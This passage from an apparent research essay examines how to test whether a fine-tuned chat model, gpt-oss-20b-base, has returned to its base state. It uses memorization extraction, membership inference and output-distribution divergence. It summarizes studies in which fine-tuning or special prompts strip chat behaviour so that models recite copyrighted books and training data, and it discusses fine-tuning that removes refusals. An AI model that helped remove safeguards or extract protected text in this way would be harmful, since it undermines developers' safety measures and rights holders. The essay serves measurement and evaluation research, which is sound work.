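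*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) explains that memorization researchers would rather miss some memorized text than report text that the model has not memorized. This is sensible when the claim is that a model contains a book, but it can mislead for a base-state claim, which also depends on the chat model not producing the text. Missing passages that the chat model could produce makes that claim look stronger. In the earlier invented example, counts of 40, 10 and 25 for the base, chat and modified models gave a recovered share of 0.5. If a better prefix had drawn 20 passages from the chat model and left the other two counts unchanged, the share would have been only 0.25.

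The tester also needs passages of the same kind that none of the models was trained on. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues use these unseen passages to set a threshold for memorization. The tester scores N of them, chooses an acceptable false positive rate α, and calculates K as α(N + 1), rounded down. A passage counts as memorized only if it scores higher than the K-th highest unseen score. With 999 unseen passages and a rate of 1%, K is 10, so the passage must beat the tenth-highest score. With fewer than 99 unseen passages, no threshold can guarantee a rate of 1%.

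The guarantee holds only if the unseen passages resemble the tested ones in source, style and length. Recent books by the same authors are a reasonable choice, but the tester has to remove any quotations from older works. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the 2025 novel that Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues paired with *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

Unseen text is also useful when comparing chat and modified models, because fine-tuning on web pages may improve the prediction of all ordinary prose. Suppose it doubles the average probability per token, from 0.06 to 0.12 on unseen novels and from 0.45 to 0.90 on a memorized passage. For the memorized passage, p rises from about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ to 0.005, so a passage that was practically impossible to extract becomes extractable. But the chat model already predicted that passage far better than unseen prose,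 and fine-tuning improved both by the same factor. This would mean that the model had become better at continuing documents in general, and that the passage had been in its weights throughout.

Finally, the test passages must be absent from the fine-tuning data, which for gpt-oss-20b-base came from FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages. A search for them should cover near-copies as well as exact copies, because a model can learn the same passage from a page with different punctuation or a few changed words. For this reason, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues treat near-copies as part of the training data. A tester who repeats the fine-tuning can avoid most of this uncertainty by first removing the test passages and their near-copies from the data.

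## Experiments in which fine-tuning brings memorized text back

A chat model that almost never recites a memorized passage may need only slightly higher token probabilities to recite it often. Several research teams have made models recite memorized text much more often by fine-tuning them on other text. In two of the experiments, this happened even though the researchers weren't trying to restore a base model, which limits what the return of memorized text can prove about gpt-oss-20b-base.

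### Early results on ChatGPT

Standard extraction methods work poorly on chat models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that existing methods could extract training text from models without chat training, such as Pythia and LLaMA. Extracting it from ChatGPT required a new kind of prompt, which made the model drop its chatbot style and produce training text 150 times as often as in normal use. The prompt did not change the weights, so they must already have contained the text.

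Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) added fine-tuning in a later version of this work, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*. They recovered thousands of training examples from commercial chat models with two methods that they describe as undoing the models' alignment. According to Cooper, a co-author, fine-tuning ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service made it produce passages from *New York Times* articles at least 50 tokens long, the usual minimum.

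As in Jack Morris's posts about gpt-oss, "undo" here could mean that the model continues raw text again or that its probabilities return to those of its base model. The fine-tuned ChatGPT did continue raw text again, which was enough for extraction to work, but this doesn't show how close its probabilities came to the base model's.

### Plot summaries and 81 books

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 as writing assistants that expand a plot summary into a passage in a given author's style. They then gave the models summaries of passages from books outside the fine-tuning data and compared the output with the real text. Models trained on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text from other authors' books.

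The tests covered 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. For 30 of the books, the fine-tuning data came from other works by the same author. For the other 51, none of which Murakami wrote, the data came only from Murakami's works.

Their main score is the share of a book's words that the model reproduced somewhere in its output:

coverage = (words of the book that lie in at least one match) / (all words of the book)

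A match is a run of at least five consecutive words that appears in both an output and the book. The researchers sampled 100 outputs for each summary, compared each output with the whole book and pooled the matches. If a match contained a run of five or more words that also appeared in the prompt, they removed those words, because summaries often contain exact phrases from the book.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had an average coverage of 7.36% and never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. It wrote passages with the right events in its own words and did not refuse the task. Sally Rooney's *Normal People* opens with Marianne answering the door, but GPT-4o began its version "In the afternoon light filtering through Marianne's kitchen". Because of the cost, the team ran this baseline on all the books only for GPT-4o, but it reports that the other two models behaved the same way in preliminary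 tests.

Coverage averaged 35.2% for the books tested after fine-tuning on the same author's other works and 48.5% for those tested after fine-tuning on Murakami's. The second group's coverage was higher, probably because it includes more bestsellers, such as *Twilight*. Coverage rose with a book's popularity, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between coverage and the number of Goodreads ratings. The choice of training author mattered little, since coverage of the same books differed by only about 3% on average when the team replaced Murakami with randomly chosen authors.

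The table shows GPT-4o's results for five books before and after fine-tuning on Murakami.

| Book | Coverage before | Coverage after | Longest match before | Longest match after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9% | 91.9% | 11 words | 394 words |
| *The Hunger Games* | 9.8% | 79.2% | 15 words | 467 words |
| *The Kite Runner* | 7.1% | 73.7% | 19 words | 165 words |
| *The Client* | 7.7% | 47.2% | 15 words | 20 words |
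| *Beach Read* | 7.2% | 38.0% | 13 words | 17 words |

The first three books are clear cases of memorization, because no model writes 165 consecutive words of a novel by chance, and a summary half as long as the passage cannot supply them. The last two are much less clear. Coverage of John Grisham's thriller *The Client* rose sixfold, but the longest match grew by only five words.

### Three versions of Llama

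Meta has published both the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-405B, so Liu and colleagues could make a comparison that is impossible for gpt-oss. They measured coverage of the same books in the base model, the chat model, and the chat model after fine-tuning on Murakami.

| Version of Llama-3.1-405B | Coverage of the tested books |
|---|---|
| Base model | up to 92.0% |
| Chat model | 10.5% to 24.5% |
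| Chat model fine-tuned on Murakami | 49.7% to 80.3% |

The longest passage the base model reproduced was 2,680 words. After post-training, the model could no longer reproduce most of the text, but fine-tuning on an unrelated author brought much of it back. The same happened with two French novels, although the fine-tuning text was only a few Japanese novels in English translation. Those could hardly have taught the model the wording of a French book, so the chat model must have kept that wording in its weights despite its low score.

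The ranges also set a minimum for the recovered share, (M − C) / (B − C). The share is smallest when M, the fine-tuned model's score, is at the bottom of its range and C and B are at the top of theirs. With M at 49.7, C at 24.5 and B at 92.0, it is 25.2 / 67.5, or 0.37, so every book in the comparison should have a share at least that high. If the same book has the highest score for all three versions, its share is (80.3 − 24.5) / (92.0 − 24.5), or 0.83.

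Even the fine-tuned model's best result is 11.7 points below the base model's best. Coverage alone cannot show whether the missing text is gone from the weights or is still there and needs a different kind of fine-tuning to bring it out.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of safety post-training. The chat model differs from the base model in everything Meta did after pretraining, including teaching it to follow instructions and write like an assistant. Any of this could have lowered its coverage. In its baseline test, GPT-4o accepted the task but still did not recite, which suggests that writing habits matter a great deal. Researchers would need checkpoints from immediately before and after safety training to measure how much it contributes. The published checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B may make this possible.

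### Cooper's objections to the coverage score

In September 2026, Cooper published a critique of the study. Cooper agrees that fine-tuning can reveal text memorized earlier and that the matches hundreds of words long are real. Cooper's objections concern coverage, and they also apply to the Llama figures, which use the same score.

One objection is that a five-word match is far below the usual minimum of about 37 words. Pooling the outputs makes short matches more likely, since a book with 300 excerpts produces 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book itself. If a five-word phrase appears in just one output, the score counts it as covered everywhere it occurs in the book. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no match was longer than 20 words. *The Client* and *Beach Read* in the table are two of these.

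Cooper also argues that the summaries may leak the text. They are about half as long as the passages, follow the same order and contain many of the same names and distinctive words. In Cooper's invented example, a summary mentions Frodo, a companion called Sam, and a decision to go down to a marsh at night. A good writer who had never seen the book could turn this into "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh". If the book contains those eight words, they count as memorized, because no run of five appears in the summary.

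To find out how much coverage arises in these ways, Cooper proposes running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, as a negative control. The study did include an experiment with different fine-tuning data, but Cooper points out that this does not vary whether the model had been trained on the tested book before fine-tuning.

The current version of the paper does not cite Cooper's note, but its two controls and table of match lengths answer some of the objections.

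In one control, Liu and colleagues compared pairs of unrelated books and found that the text of one covered only 0.9% of the other on average. When they compared the fine-tuned models' outputs for one book with the text of another, average coverage was 11.1%. Common phrases therefore explain some of the 48.5% average but not most of it. The control does not rule out leakage from the summaries, because a summary of one novel does not supply the names and events of another. The paper also has no test on books published after training.

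The other control tests whether a summary's resemblance to its passage predicts recitation. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, the correlations of four resemblance measures with the longest match were all between −0.09 and 0.09. This is good evidence that leakage does not produce the long matches. It provides little evidence about the five-word matches, because the researchers did not use coverage in this calculation.

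The models also often recited a part of the book other than the one in the summary. This was not designed as a control, but it may be better evidence against leakage, because a summary of a different scene could not have supplied the recited words. Among matches longer than 20 words, it happened in 39.9% of cases for GPT-4o, 21.1% for Gemini and 14.3% for DeepSeek. One passage of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to summaries of 23 different excerpts.

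### How much of the coverage is long matches

The table of match lengths assigns each covered word to the longest match that contains it. In the books tested after fine-tuning on Murakami, the longest match was five to nine words for 76.6% of covered words, 10 to 19 words for 11.7%, 20 to 49 for 6.1%, and 50 or more for 5.6%.

These percentages are shares of the covered words. Multiplying them by coverage gives the share of the whole book, which is about 2.7% for the average book (0.485 × 0.056) and 68.9% for *Coraline* in GPT-4o (0.919 × 0.75).

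| Books and model | Coverage | Share of covered words in matches of 50 or more words | Share of the whole book in such matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline*, GPT-4o | 91.9% | 75.0% | 68.9% |
| *The Hunger Games*, GPT-4o | 79.2% | 55.0% | 43.6% |
| Average after training on Murakami, three models | 48.5% | 5.6% | about 2.7% |
| Average after training on the same author, three models | 35.2% | 1.7% | about 0.6% |

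For most books, the 5.6% suggests that coverage does come from short, generic matches, although Liu and colleagues cite it as a sign that it does not. The usual 37-word minimum falls inside the 20-to-49-word group, so between 2.7% and 5.7% of an average book would pass it, roughly a tenth of the headline figure or less.

The result does hold for a few famous books, though. After fine-tuning, more than two thirds of *Coraline* appeared in runs of at least 50 words, while the chat version of GPT-4o, given the same kind of summaries, never reproduced more than 11 consecutive words of it. Despite Cooper's critique, the evidence still supports the claim that fine-tuning brings back long memorized passages. Showing that it brings back half of a typical book would require running the missing control.

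The comparison of Llama models falls between these two. The base model had clearly memorized long stretches, and the fine-tuned model's lowest coverage was more than twice the chat model's highest. But the exact recovered share is doubtful, because fine-tuning can raise coverage without lengthening the matches. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on machine-written stories, its coverage of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% to 19.4%, while its longest match stayed at 18 words. If 13 points of the fine-tuned Llama's coverage were false matches of this kind, and the other two versions had none, the two recovered shares calculated above would drop from 0.37 to about 0.18 and from 0.83 to about 0.63. Recovery would still be substantial for the best book, but it would be an overstatement to say that fine-tuning recovered most of the memorized text for the worst.

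### Which training text brings memories back

To find out what makes the fine-tuning work, Liu and colleagues trained the models on the machine-written stories and, separately, on novels by Virginia Woolf, which are in the public domain. After training on Woolf, coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* was about as high as after training on Murakami. The stories had a much weaker effect, which Liu and colleagues described as "near-zero extraction" in a conference abstract, but the current version no longer uses that phrase.

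Cooper objects to treating 19.4% coverage as almost nothing in a control but as nearly a fifth of a memorized book elsewhere. After training on the stories, the other two models also produced some long matches, of up to 64 words for Gemini and 90 for DeepSeek. These matches are probably real memorization, but without a full chat baseline for these models, it is unclear whether training on the stories brought the text out or the models could already produce it.

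The researchers think overlap with pretraining is the crucial difference. Woolf's novels are almost certainly in the models' pretraining data, and the machine-written stories are not. They cite *Replaying Pre-training Data Improves Fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026), which found that mixing pretraining data into fine-tuning reactivates earlier knowledge, even for unrelated tasks.

This explanation is plausible but not established. Woolf's prose differs from the machine-written stories in style as well as in age and origin, and training on literary prose may just make a model write more like a novelist. A cleaner test would use human-written novels published after pretraining. If they worked as well as Woolf's, style would be the better explanation.

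Either explanation would apply to gpt-oss-20b-base. Morris fine-tuned it on ordinary web pages, which resemble pretraining text in style and may well overlap with it. Some memorized text would therefore probably return whether or not the rest of the model came close to its base state.

Fine-tuning can also store new text quickly. In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025), a code model memorized 55% of the test samples after one pass over the fine-tuning data and 61% after three. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers could already extract 120 of 917 samples from StarCoder2-3B, but 107 of those were software licenses, which appear in many files. Code is repetitive and some of it is easy to guess, so the rate for novels is probably lower. Still, the result strengthens the case for keeping test passages out of the fine-tuning data, as the study of 81 books did.

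### The same adapter on two models

An experiment with email addresses separates memory from new learning more clearly. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used six models with at most about 4 billion parameters. The models had already learned people's email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of emails from the bankrupt energy company. After the researchers trained them on Wikipedia text, the models recalled fewer addresses.

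Next they fine-tuned each model on its own guesses at addresses, without giving it any correct ones. The models recovered between 6 and 21 more of the 100 test addresses. GPT-2 Medium, for example, went from 42 to 63.

The researchers then applied the low-rank adapters trained for GPT-2 Medium, unchanged, to a matching model that had never seen the 100 addresses. This model got 13 right both before and after, presumably ones that anyone could guess from a name. Since the adapters were identical, the 21 additional addresses that the other model got right must depend on what it had learned earlier.

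The book study lacks this kind of negative control. The gain also did not require training on the people in the test. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium using only other people's names, it still rose from 42 to about 57, and none of the correct test addresses appeared in the fine-tuning data.

The experiment is limited as a simulation of safety post-training because its middle stage was ordinary training on Wikipedia, which does not teach a model to refuse. Email addresses also follow patterns, and recovery was much weaker when the researchers paired names with arbitrary answers. A page of a novel has no such simple pattern, so the numbers do not apply to books.

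### What recovery says about the base state

One of these last two teams fine-tuned GPT-4o to turn a plot summary into a passage of the requested kind, and the other fine-tuned GPT-2 models to answer questions about email addresses. Neither team was trying to rebuild a base model, yet memorized material came back in both cases, so its return cannot show that a model has been restored.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little a positive result adds. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a modified model is really back at its base state. A restored model would pass a memorization test 95% of the time, and a model that had merely trained on human prose would pass it 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a restored model after a pass is

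(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 0.12

The pass raises the tester's probability that the model has been restored from 10% to about 12%. A failure would instead have lowered it to (0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.20), or about 3%, so the test is better at refuting a claim of restoration than at supporting one. If the real base model can recite a passage easily and the modified model cannot, the modified model has not returned to the base state.

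A recovered share close to 1 on many passages would be somewhat stronger evidence, but the fine-tuned Llama did not reach that level on every book.

### Lost refusals with the text still hidden

None of these experiments measured both refusals and recitation in the same model before and after fine-tuning, so there is no direct evidence on how often the two change together. There are good reasons to think one can change without the other, which would make memorization a less reliable sign that safeguards are gone.

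In the book study, GPT-4o did not refuse the summaries but wrote its own version instead of reciting the text. Training that removed only its refusals would presumably leave it still paraphrasing *Coraline* while answering requests that it used to decline. Some fine-tuning does leave the text hidden. When GPT-4o was fine-tuned on machine-written stories, its longest match did not grow. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so that model may also have refused less often, but the experiment did not test for this.

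Unlearning, a type of training that directly suppresses chosen information, can also make memorized text much harder to recover. When Li and colleagues repeated their experiment on models that had gone through unlearning, fine-tuning recovered almost nothing. Recall went from 71.0% to 71.3% after a mild version of unlearning and stayed at 32.0% after a stronger one. The suppressed addresses may no longer have been in the weights, or this particular fine-tuning may have been unable to recover them. Either way, someone could in principle apply unlearning to a few books and separately remove a model's refusals.

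Ordinary fine-tuning could also accidentally make memorized text harder to extract, because small changes in token probabilities can stop an exact recitation. This could happen even when the fine-tuning makes a model answer harmful requests. A tester who finds that a modified model recites no more than the original chat model therefore cannot conclude that its safety post-training still works.

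## Membership inference on pretraining data

Extraction detects only passages that a model can recite or nearly recite. The model gives most training text only slightly higher probabilities than it would have without training on it, and these are far too low for recitation. Membership inference uses this difference to judge whether a text was in the training data. Researchers call texts in the training data members and all other texts non-members. A tester could use this method to check a base-state claim on thousands of ordinary web pages instead of a few famous books, if the difference is large enough to measure and the tester knows which pages are members.

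### Scores for a single text

The simplest score is L(x; M), the loss of the model M on the text x. The tester picks a threshold and classifies texts with a lower loss as members. Its weakness is that loss depends mainly on how predictable a text is. Almost any model has a low loss on a standard software license, and a model can have a high loss on an eccentric poem even after training on it.

One remedy is to subtract the loss under a reference model, ideally a similar model that did not train on x:

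L(x; M) − L(x; M_ref)

If the license has a loss of 0.5 in both models, its score is 0. If the poem has a loss of 3.8 in M and 4.0 in the reference model, its score is −0.2, so the poem is more likely to be a member even though its loss is much higher.

The Min-K% score needs no reference model. It averages the penalties of only the least probable K% of tokens, on the theory that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability. For example, one ten-token passage might have a penalty of 1 on every token, while another has a penalty of 0.25 on eight tokens and 4 on the other two. Both have an average loss of 1. With K at 20, the first passage scores 1 and the second scores 4, so the first looks more like a member.

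### How researchers measure accuracy

Suppose a test gives four members the scores 9, 6, 4 and 3, and four non-members the scores 7, 5, 2 and 1, where a higher score means membership is more likely. There are 16 ways to pair a member with a non-member, and the member has the higher score in 11 of them. The ratio 11/16, or 0.69, is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of members that the test flags against the share of non-members it flags, as the threshold moves. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

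A test can have a decent AUC and still identify few members with confidence. In this example, the tester has to set the threshold above 7 to avoid every false alarm, and the test then identifies only the member with a score of 9. Its true-positive rate is 25% at a false-positive rate of zero. With larger samples, researchers often allow a false-positive rate of 1%, at which random guessing would also identify 1% of the members.

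### Near-chance results and misleading successes

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five methods on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on a public collection called the Pile. The Pile has separate training and test sets, so the researchers knew which texts had been used in training. On a sample from the whole collection, the loss score had an AUC of 0.513 for the largest model, and using a reference model raised it only to 0.558. No method exceeded 0.6 on any type of text except computer code.

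One reason is that pretraining uses each text only about once among billions of tokens, so a single text has little effect on the weights. Another is that non-members share wording with members. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the non-member Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training set.

Earlier studies had reported much higher accuracy, but often on texts that differed in date as well as in membership. One popular benchmark, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from 2023 onward as non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that only counted the words in each article, without access to a language model. It identified 94.7% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5%, far more than any membership test had identified on the same articles.

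To avoid this problem, Wang and colleagues used models saved partway through training. The developers had shuffled the training texts, so the texts used before the save (members) differed only by chance from those scheduled for later (non-members). None of the six methods scored significantly above 0.5 on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

Differences in topic and quality between members and non-members can distort results in either direction. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 methods on chat versions of OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is public. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. When they dropped the matching for web pages about mathematics, the AUC of the loss score rose by 0.29, while the AUC of a score that divides the loss by the text's compressed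 size fell by 0.31.

### Results with stronger methods

With matched texts, Shi and colleagues' best AUC was 0.68 averaged over all kinds of training data and 0.61 for pretraining data alone. School math problems from a later training stage were an exception, with an AUC near 1 in the largest model (32 billion parameters).

Low scores might mean that training leaves almost no trace, or only that methods that use little compute miss it. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models. Their method uses many reference models, some trained on the text in question and some not, and checks which group the target model's loss fits better. With 128 reference models, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699 for models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters that had trained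 on each text once, and it did not rise steadily with model size. It reached 0.797 for a model that had trained on the same texts ten times. The final version, *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), adds that random variation in training makes many decisions about individual texts no more reliable than a coin flip.

Repetition has an even larger effect in the Hubble models, which Wei, Godbole and colleagues built for research on memorization (*Hubble*). They trained some models on ordinary text and others on the same text with passages inserted at random. For passages from little-known books, the loss score had an AUC of 0.539 when the model had trained on one copy, 0.732 with 16 and 0.996 with 64.

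Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the trace of a single exposure most directly. They repeated the last stage of base-model training for OLMo 2 1B, replacing 0.135% of the tokens with documents of their own. They had first paired 7,814 documents with others of similar source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which document in each pair went in. The rest of the data, and its order, matched the Allen Institute's original run. The institute's model therefore shows what theirs would have been like without the inserted documents.

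The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model. A single exposure raised a document's average log-probability by 0.0221 nats per token relative to its partner's. Over a 50-token passage, this multiplies the probability of an exact recitation by e^(50 × 0.0221), or about 3. A probability of 10⁻²⁰ would rise to 3 × 10⁻²⁰, so an extraction test would show no change.

How much of this trace a tester can detect depends on the reference model.

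| Reference model | AUC | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Pairs needed to test a collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (loss alone) | 0.519 | 1.4% | not reported |
| Model from before the last stage | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| Same data in a different order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| Exact twin | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |

The last column gives the number of matched pairs a tester needs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model trained on one side of the pairs. The loss score misses most of the evidence of training because differences in difficulty between documents affect loss far more than one exposure does. Even with the exact twin, the test identifies few individual members. If 5% of the candidate documents were members, only 17% of the documents it flagged would be members. A refined score that accounts for the noise in each document raises the share of members identified from 3.8%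 to 8.8%.

Pooling many documents works much better. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) had already used this approach to test whole documents and datasets. A base-state claim concerns pretraining data in general, so a tester needs only the average over a collection, even if the evidence about each text is weak.

A positive membership result also does not mean that a text can be extracted. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' test rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were. Even the easiest of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Membership and extraction tests can therefore produce different results when used to check whether a modified model has recovered its memorization of training data.

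### The gap in the base, chat and modified models

For a base-state claim, the useful quantity is the gap:

G = average loss on non-members − average loss on members

The tester measures it on the same two sets of texts in the base, chat and modified models. The table gives invented losses for the base and chat models and for two possible modified models.

| Model | Loss on members | Loss on non-members | Gap |
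|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.40 | 2.45 | 0.05 |
| Chat | 2.80 | 2.82 | 0.02 |
| Modified model A | 2.50 | 2.52 | 0.02 |
| Modified model B | 2.48 | 2.52 | 0.04 |

Model A's loss fell by 0.30 both on pretraining text and on pages it had never trained on, so the recovered share of the gap between them is zero. Fine-tuning made the model better at predicting web pages in general. Using only the loss on pretraining text would give a misleading recovered share of (2.50 − 2.80) / (2.40 − 2.80), or 0.75. For model B, the recovered share of the gap is (0.04 − 0.02) / (0.05 − 0.02), or 0.67, which would be some evidence that its memory had returned.

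A fall in loss on web text is therefore no evidence of restored memory. Banaei and colleagues saw a similar general improvement. Most of the text they inserted came from arXiv, a site for scientific papers, and loss fell by 0.0421 nats per token on other arXiv papers that neither model had trained on. Training on a paper itself lowered its loss by a smaller additional amount, 0.0232 nats per token.

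Comparing gaps also removes a problem that troubles ordinary membership tests. Let d be the difference in difficulty between the two sets of texts and m the effect of memory, so that G = d + m. If d is the same in all three models, it cancels out of the recovered share:

(G_M − G_C) / (G_B − G_C) = (m_M − m_C) / (m_B − m_C)

The subscripts stand for the modified, chat and base models. Members can therefore be somewhat easier or harder to predict than non-members without spoiling the comparison. Both groups must still be the same kind of text, because fine-tuning can change d. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange that neither model had trained on gained only 0.0066 nats per token. If a tester had mistaken the unseen arXiv papers for members and used these posts as non-members, the gap would have grown by 0.0355. This increase, which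 would not have come from memorization, is larger than the whole effect of training on a document.

Fine-tuning may also change the gap between members and non-members within one kind of text. *Fine-tuning can Help Detect Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a little fine-tuning on new text from the same domain improves a model's predictions more for non-members than for members, perhaps because members have less room to improve. When Shi and colleagues tested this on matched texts, the change in loss separated members from non-members with an average AUC of about 0.64, roughly the same as the loss alone. Fine-tuning on web pages could therefore shrink the gap and make a modified model falsely appear to have forgotten pretraining text. A tester can estimate this effect by giving the base model the same fine-tuning and measuring how much its gap changes.

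The gap can grow for the wrong reason if the fine-tuning data contains some of the members. This is a real risk with web pages, because the members may well appear in other huge collections of web text, while the tester chose the non-members because they were absent from one. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that fine-tuning data is also much easier to detect than pretraining data, because developers use less of it and often repeat it. The tester therefore has to remove all test texts from the fine-tuning data, as in an extraction test.

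### How post-training changes the gap

If post-training leaves the gap almost unchanged, there is little for later fine-tuning to restore. Banaei and colleagues tested whether it does by putting their model and its twin through the Allen Institute's full post-training recipe. Both models were trained first on example replies, then on pairs of better and worse replies, and finally with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics. They scored the documents as plain text, without a chat template.

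| Stage | Effect of one exposure (nats per token) | AUC with the twin as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0221 | 0.767 |
| After example replies | 0.0155 | 0.731 |
| After pairs of replies | 0.0199 | 0.708 |
| After reinforcement learning (chat model) | 0.0196 | 0.697 |

The finished chat model kept 89% of the effect. Liu and colleagues found a large fall in recitation in the chat version of Llama-3.1-405B. The two results are compatible because small changes in a few token probabilities can prevent a long recitation while leaving most of the average trace. The 89% figure comes from one small model and reflects the whole post-training recipe, so it does not isolate safety post-training. Heavier post-training might erase more.

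A recovered share is hard to measure because so little was lost. The base and chat models differ by only 0.0025 nats per token. The spreads and the correlation that Banaei and colleagues report imply a standard error for this difference of about 0.0006 with all 4,832 pairs and about 0.0028 with 200 pairs. A recovered share computed from 200 pairs would be meaningless because the error would be larger than the difference itself.

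The gap also grew during post-training, from 0.0155 after training on example replies to 0.0199 after training on pairs of replies. If a tester mistook the first model for the finished chat model and the second for a modified model, the recovered share would be (0.0199 − 0.0155) / (0.0221 − 0.0155), or 0.67. The tester might conclude that two thirds of the lost memory had returned, although the second model had only gone through more post-training. A rise in the gap is therefore weak evidence of a return to the base state unless other measures agree.

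Even the AUC moved the other way at this step, falling from 0.731 to 0.708, because the effect became more uneven across documents. The change also varied by type of text. Over the whole recipe, the AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.745 for Stack Exchange posts but rose slightly for arXiv papers, from 0.718 to 0.737. A tester would therefore conclude that post-training had hidden much of the model's memory or none of it, depending on whether they used only forum posts or only scientific papers.

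### Finding texts with known membership

Most open-weight models cannot be tested this way, because their developers do not disclose the training data. The checkpoint method that Wang and colleagues used requires the data, its order and models saved during training, and they note that the developers of families such as Llama and Qwen do not release all of this. Shi and colleagues found only two model families besides OLMo for which they could verify whether their test texts were in the training data.

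For gpt-oss-20b-base, whose original training data is also undisclosed, a tester could assume that widely copied old web pages are members and use pages written after the model's release as non-members. This has the same date problem as WikiMIA. The difference in difficulty would cancel only if fine-tuning improved the model equally on old and new pages, which is doubtful because Morris fine-tuned only on pages older than the non-members.

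Models with public training data include those in *Olmo 3* (2025) and the Apertus family, which *WildTrace* (2026) uses. Apertus has models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. For these models, a tester can look up members instead of guessing, but still has to find non-members that match them.

Planting text also solves the matching problem, because the texts added to the training data are chosen at random. In Hubble, researchers inserted passages between 1 and 256 times each and held back others at random as non-members. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained OLMo 2 1B with ten experiments built into the data, including random strings planted to measure memorization, and used the original model as the control. In one experiment, their model completed 74.4% of the test sequences word for word, although none appeared verbatim in the training data. Non-members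 therefore also need to have no near-copies in the training data.

The model and twin that Banaei and colleagues built come closest to what a base-state test needs, because the team plans to release versions of both from before and after post-training. A tester could give both chat models the same fine-tuning on web pages, excluding the planted documents, and check whether the effect of exposure moves from 0.0196 nats per token back toward the base model's 0.0221. Both models would get better at predicting web pages in general, so that improvement would largely cancel. Documents that the model trained on several times would give a clearer signal. In the base model, the effect for papers inserted eight times was 0.1593 nats per token, about seven times the effect of a single copy.

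## Distance between output distributions and between weights

Two models can reproduce the same documents equally well and still continue most other texts differently. Jack Morris's claim to have recovered the base model's distribution "with some error" covers every prediction that gpt-oss-20b-base makes, so memorization tests cannot settle it. The direct test is to give the modified model and the base model the same text and compare their next-token probabilities. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this for gpt-oss. But researchers have compared other chat models with their published base models, and the results suggest how large the error could be and where in a text to look for it.

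### Comparing two predictions

Suppose that only three tokens can come next. The base model gives them the probabilities P = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the chat model gives them Q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The KL divergence is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

= 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.040 nats

KL(P ‖ Q) is the average extra log loss from predicting the base model's tokens with the chat model's probabilities. Swapping the two models gives KL(Q ‖ P) ≈ 0.047 nats, so the order matters slightly here.

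The order of the models in a KL divergence matters much more when one model gives a high probability to a token that has almost none under the other. Suppose the chat model opens its reply to some request with "Sorry" 90% of the time and the base model does so 0.1% of the time. The KL divergence is 5.9 nats with the chat model first and 2.3 nats with the base model first. Two published figures are therefore hard to compare unless both are reported with their direction.

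The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this problem by treating both models alike. It averages the two distributions into a mixture Z = (P + Q)/2 and then averages the KL divergence of each model from the mixture:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ Z) + ½ KL(Q ‖ Z)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.011 nats in the three-token example and 0.52 nats in the "Sorry" example, and it cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team used it in *Sparse but Critical* (2026) because it is symmetric and its upper limit keeps a few extreme positions from dominating an average. It also stays finite when the software keeps only each model's most probable tokens, whereas the KL divergence can become infinite.

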